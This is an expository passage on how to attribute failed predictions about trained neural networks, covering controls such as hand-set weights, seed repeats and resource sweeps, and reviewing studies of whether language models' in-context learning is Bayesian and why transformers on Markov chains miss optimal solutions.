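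Their prediction test is better evidence, because it could have failed. They trained networks on pictures with 11 levels of added noise, inferred utilities and costs from the results, and predicted the accuracy of networks trained at levels in between. For each design and class, the average error was at most 5.9 percentage points. However, they did not compare this with averaging the accuracies at the two neighbouring noise levels. That method needs no utilities or costs and might predict just as well when the levels are so close together.

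## When a prediction fails, which assumption is at fault?

A failed prediction shows that at least one of the claims behind it is false, but not which one. Philosophers call this the Duhem problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem, who argued in 1906 that no experiment can test a physical hypothesis without auxiliary assumptions. A theorist who wants to keep the hypothesis can therefore blame one of those assumptions instead.

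When we know a network's resources exactly, we can't blame a failed prediction on a mistake about them, such as the wrong number of layers. Five other assumptions could still be at fault: that the theorist stated the right objective, that the theorist stated the right training data, that training reached the optimum, that the network uses the capacity it has, and that the theorist worked out the optimum correctly.

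Suppose a network designed to see three symbols trains on coins from the original bag, with squared error as the penalty. After heads-tails-tails-tails it should forecast 0.20, but it forecasts 0.33. A failure of any of the five assumptions could produce this result:

| What went wrong | After HTTT | After TTTT | After THHT | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.200 |
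| Objective: errors on heads cost double | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.219 |
| Data: nearly fair coins (three imaginary heads and three tails) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.210 |
| Training: each forecast moved only 5/9 of the way from 0.50 to its optimum | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.210 |
| Capacity: the network uses only the last symbol | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.222 |
| Derivation: the window holds four symbols, not three | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.194 |

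The last column gives the ordinary squared error on fresh coins from the original bag. Comparing forecasts on more sequences rules out some of the explanations. For example, a network that forecasts 0.17 after four tails but 0.33 after HTTT must be using the fourth symbol. But the rows for the wrong data and for unfinished training give the same forecasts on every sequence, because pulling forecasts towards 0.50 has the same effect as adding imaginary heads and tails. The finished network's forecasts can't distinguish between these two explanations, so the experimenter has to intervene in the training.

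### Controls that a network allows

The assumption about the training data is the easiest to check. If a program draws every training coin from the stated bag, that assumption can't be at fault. The training program also specifies the objective, but the theorist has to read the whole program, because weight decay and early-stopping rules can both change the result. Rerunning the training without them shows by how much.

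The most informative control is to set the weights by hand. An attention layer that gives three symbols equal weight computes their average, $h/3$, and the best forecast is then

$$\frac{h+1}{5}=\frac15+\frac35\cdot\frac h3,$$

so the output stage needs only two numbers. The hand-set network has an average penalty of 0.200. If the trained network's penalty is 0.210, training has missed a better solution that the same architecture allows. If it is 0.194, the derivation is wrong, because no network can beat a true optimum.

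Training can also start from the hand-set weights. If the forecasts stay the same, the solution is stable and the problem is that training fails to reach it from other starting points. If they drift steadily, either the objective differs from the stated one or the derived solution isn't the best.

Theorists often simplify a derivation by considering only some of the possible weights, which can also make the derived optimum wrong. *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (2025) checks for this in a layer of linear attention that learns from short random sequences, comparing layers restricted to sparse weight matrices with layers that can use dense ones. Their losses converged to nearly the same value, so the restriction apparently did not worsen performance in that experiment.

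Repeating the training from different random starting weights, or seeds, shows whether a failure was bad luck. The number of runs matters, since ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26% (at 95% confidence). Training for longer shows whether training had stopped too early.

A resource sweep tests the limit itself by training otherwise identical networks with different amounts of one resource. The theorist should state both the direction and the size of the change beforehand. Larger networks usually do better for many reasons, so a correct direction is weak evidence. If memory limits the coin predictor, increasing memory from three symbols to four should lower the penalty by 0.0056, and increasing numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits should change almost nothing. Unless the size is stated first, the theorist can refit the account at each step, as happened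 with the complexity penalty for networks of different widths.

A sweep can also mislead because adding a resource may make a network easier or harder to train. Repeating the hand-set control at every size separates this effect from a change in what the network can represent.

### Is in-context learning Bayesian?

Attribution is much harder for a commercial language model, where outsiders have few of these controls. Several theorists have proposed that such models learn from their context by approximate Bayesian inference. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a consequence of this proposal called the martingale property:

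$$\Pr(Z_{n+1}=z\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n)=\Pr(Z_{n+k}=z\mid Z_1,\dots,Z_n).$$

Given the same $n$ observations, the forecast for the next one must equal the forecast for any later one. For example, a coin predictor with complete memory gives heads a probability of 1/5 after three tails. Its forecast for the toss after next must average over both results of the next toss. Heads has a probability of 1/5 and would raise the forecast to 2/6, while tails has a probability of 4/5 and would lower it to 1/6, so the average is again 1/5.

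A Bayesian predictor must have this property if it treats the data as exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Falck and colleagues give the example of a drug company that uses a language model to fill in results for the second half of a clinical trial. If the property fails, the prediction for a patient can depend on whether the model fills in that patient's result first or last.

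The researchers repeatedly gave models 50 coin tosses and had them generate 25 or 100 more. They checked whether the later tosses had the same average as the earlier ones, allowing for the variation expected from a Bayesian predictor. With 25 generated tosses, most models passed, and GPT-4 was the main exception. With 100, failures were more common. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on made-up medical records written in words.

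To allow for occasional errors, Falck and colleagues kept the runs fairly short and removed outliers. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step goes wrong at least once in 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs. They also checked that the choice of prior made almost no difference to the coin tests, which rules it out as an explanation for a failed prediction there.

They conclude that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. What the results count against is the combination of Bayesian inference and treating the data as exchangeable. Four simple predictors show the difference. The numbers are their forecasts of heads after three tails, before they see any further tosses:

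| Predictor | Next toss | Second toss | Tenth toss | Has the property? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with complete memory | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Bayesian for a process that switches sides 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.45 | No |
| Constrained optimum for a three-symbol memory | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.46 | No |
| Leaky average that starts at 0.50 and moves a fifth of the way to each symbol | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | Yes |

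The three-symbol memory's later forecasts are for tosses it would generate itself. As it generates them, the original tails drop out of its memory, so the average drifts towards 0.50. The three-symbol memory therefore fails the test, even though it is the best predictor its memory allows. The leaky average passes, although it isn't optimal for the bag and depends on the order of past tosses.

Failing the test therefore doesn't refute constrained optimality. Falck and colleagues' longest coin sequences had 150 tosses, which fit easily in these models' contexts, so context length can't explain the failures. But the models may have used only part of the sequence. Their predictions may also have depended on patterns in it, which would be reasonable for a system trained on text, where order usually matters. Without the training data, nobody can calculate how an optimal predictor would have treated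 the tosses.

Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, attribute order effects to positional encodings, the signals that tell a transformer where each token is. This is plausible because attention by itself ignores order. They argue that models can still be close to Bayesian when their predictions are averaged over different orders. They predict that violations of the martingale property shrink in proportion to $\log n/n$ as the number of observations $n$ grows.

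This is a new prediction, so the reply is more than an excuse for a failure. To test it, Chlon and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 sequences with equal numbers of ones and zeros. At each length, they measured the absolute change in the last symbol's log-probability when the model was given one more symbol before it. They removed a repeating pattern using seven fitted parameters and a smoothing step. Their curve, with two more fitted parameters, then explained 76% of the variation, while a curve proportional to $1/n$ fitted poorly.

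But this measurement doesn't test the martingale property, which allows each new observation to change the forecast as long as the expected change is zero. The measurement uses only the size of each change, so ordinary learning registers as a violation. On these sequences, an ideal coin predictor with complete memory would score about 0.11 at length 10 and 0.010 at length 100. The curve fitted to GPT-3 gives about 0.04 and 0.004.

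The predicted sizes don't help either. Chlon and colleagues expected violations of 0.2 to 0.4 for lengths between 10 and 100, far above their own curve. They say the curve's coefficient, 0.18, agrees well with their theoretical bound. But with the values they assume for GPT-3, the bound is at least 19,200, so a coefficient 100,000 times as large would also have satisfied it.

Another of their predictions came true, but it was very unlikely to fail. Averaging over $k$ random orders made the spread of the forecasts almost exactly proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Averaging independent samples has this effect for any predictor, Bayesian or not.

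The claim that positional encodings cause order effects is still testable, because an experimenter can change the encodings and leave everything else alone. A revised version of the paper describes two such experiments. One alters the position numbers in an open-weight model without retraining it, and the other trains small transformers on coin tosses with four kinds of encoding or none. The revision also presents positional encodings as only one possible source of order effects.

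Positional encodings don't force a network to make large errors of this kind. Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained two-layer transformers with positional encodings on coin tosses, and the networks closely followed the Bayesian forecasts at every bias and length tested. One network had trained only on coins with a bias of 0.2 or 0.8, and another on every bias equally. On coins with those two biases, the first network's total loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, compared with a difference of 2.290 bits between the corresponding Bayesian predictors. A transformer can therefore learn to ignore order almost completely if doing so improves its predictions on the training data, so a language model's training data are at least as plausible an explanation for such errors as its positional encodings.

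### A better solution that training misses

In a binary Markov chain, the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one, so a predictor needs only that symbol. Yet *Attention with Markov* (2024) shows that training can leave a one-layer transformer making the same forecast whatever the current symbol is.

With $p=0.9$ and $q=0.6$, for example, the best forecast of a 1 is 0.90 after a 0 and 0.40 after a 1, for an average loss of 0.770 bits. Because 60% of the symbols are 1s, a constant forecast of 0.60 has a loss of 0.971 bits. *Attention with Markov* proves that some setting of the transformer's weights gives the best forecasts. But if $p+q$ is greater than 1 and the network uses the same vector to read symbols in and to score them at the output (weight tying), the constant forecast is also a local minimum, so no small change to the weights lowers the loss. In the experiments,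 networks with tied weights ended up at the constant forecast, while networks with separate weights learned the correct forecasts.

Setting the tied network's weights by hand shows that it can reach 0.770 bits, so a constrained-optimality account of its constant 0.60 forecast would be false. A theorist who saw only the forecasts could easily invent such an account, because 0.60 is calibrated and is the best forecast for a predictor with no memory.

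Other controls might miss the problem. If ordinary starting weights all lead to the constant forecast, runs with ten different seeds will all produce it, and longer training won't get the network out of a true local minimum. *Local to Global* (2024) studies how the outcome depends on the starting weights for the same kind of network. Separating the tied weights helps, but it also adds parameters, so the improvement alone might suggest a capacity limit. The proof that the tied network could already represent the best forecasts rules this out.

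A network can also change during a single training run. *Focus and Dilution* (2026) describes four stages in the training of a one-layer transformer on Markov chains, including one where attention grows and a later one where it becomes diluted. An experimenter who stopped during the earlier stage could mistake a temporary pattern for the network's final solution. Fixing the stopping time beforehand and checking the result against a longer run reduces this risk.

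### Capacity gaps and training gaps

For larger networks, researchers may not know how to set the best weights by hand. Feder and Urbanke try to separate a lack of capacity from a lack of training by varying both. Their networks predict sequences from known random processes, so the researchers can calculate the best possible forecasts without resource constraints. The network's excess loss equals the average divergence between these forecasts and its own. This loss includes both what the architecture can't represent and what training hasn't found.

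In their hardest task, each of 16 symbols stands for a hidden pair, and the assignment of symbols to pairs changes with every sequence. These were the gaps after 1,024 symbols:

| Layers | Training sequences, in millions | Gap, in bits per symbol |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4 | 0.105 |
| 2 | 25.6 | 0.091 |
| 8 | 12.8 | 0.0057 |
| 8 | 25.6 | 0.0024 |

Feder and Urbanke expect the part of the gap due to limited training to fall roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of training sequences. The total gap would be $F+c/N$, where $F$ is the floor set by capacity. Fitting this to the two-layer results gives a floor of 0.086 bits, so only about 0.005 bits of the remaining 0.091-bit gap would come from too little training. The eight-layer gap fell slightly faster than $1/N$, so it shows no sign of a floor.

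Two results can't test a formula with two adjustable numbers, so this split is only an estimate. Besides being deeper, the eight-layer networks were four times as wide, had about 48 times as many parameters, and followed a different learning-rate schedule. The two-layer network trained at a tenth of its peak learning rate for the last three-quarters of its training, so its apparent floor may partly reflect slow training. Feder and Urbanke acknowledge that size, training and schedule changed together, and suggest a dedicated study with several amounts of training for each architecture.

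Their tests of the unconstrained optimum are stronger. In one, they trained networks on 64 symbols that stood for pairs under a fixed assignment, then scrambled the assignment without marking the change in the network's input. As the sequence grows, a Bayesian predictor that still uses the old assignment should approach an excess loss of 2.237 bits per symbol. After 1,024 symbols, the predictor's actual excess was 2.299 bits and the network's was 2.309. The network could have failed this test by adapting to the new assignment or by breaking down completely.

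In another test, the processes behind both members of the pair changed partway through a sequence. The predicted extra loss was 0.345 bits, twice that for one change, and the measured extra loss was 0.350 bits. As Feder and Urbanke note, any predictor that treats the two parts separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so the result doesn't establish that the network was Bayesian.

They also propose a mechanism in which attention finds and counts relevant earlier symbols, and feed-forward layers turn the counts into forecasts. On this view, the hidden assignment requires more depth because the network has to collect counts before it can compare them. They label these claims hypotheses and suggest testing them by comparing attention patterns and activations with the counts required for optimal prediction. They explain why some tasks need more training by treating an untrained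 architecture as a prior over predictors, but this explanation is also unproven for these networks. Nobody has calculated that prior for a transformer or derived the two-layer minimum from the architecture.

### A test that could fail

The coin predictor is simple enough to test with every control. The network has one attention layer that sees the last $k$ symbols, followed by a linear output. It trains on coins from the original bag with squared error and no weight decay. If the network does the best its memory allows, the design and the data determine these results:

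| Memory $k$ | Forecast after $k$ tails | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.2222 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.2083 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.2000 |
| 4 | 0.167 | 0.1944 |
| 5 | 0.143 | 0.1905 |

The experimenter could then proceed as follows:

1. Publish the table and the formula for all the other forecasts before training. Count a run as successful if every forecast is within 0.01 of its prediction, and require at least nine successes in ten runs at each memory size.
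2. Set the weights by hand for each $k$ and calculate the average penalty. With five symbols there are only 32 possible inputs, so this calculation needs no sampling. If the results differ from the table, correct the derivation before going on.
3. Train from the hand-set weights. If the forecasts leave the permitted range, look for an error in the objective, the data or the training settings.
4. Train ten networks from random weights for each $k$, for a length chosen beforehand. Then double the length and report both results.
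5. Repeat the runs with twice the numerical precision, which should move no forecast by more than 0.01.
6. Repeat them with the bag of nearly fair coins that adds ten imaginary heads and ten imaginary tails. With $k=3$, the forecast after three tails should now be 0.43 instead of 0.20.

A leaky average would fail this test because its forecasts depend on the order of the symbols. A network that used only part of its window would also fail.

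Suppose the networks with $k=5$ all settle at a penalty of 0.1944, the best result for four symbols, and training for longer doesn't help. If the hand-set weights reach 0.1905 and stay there during further training, the architecture can use the fifth symbol and the stated objective rewards it. The account then fails for $k=5$, because the networks are not doing the best their memory allows. The theorist can add the training method to the list of limits, but must then make a new prediction, such as which starting weights would lead to trained networks that use the fifth symbol.
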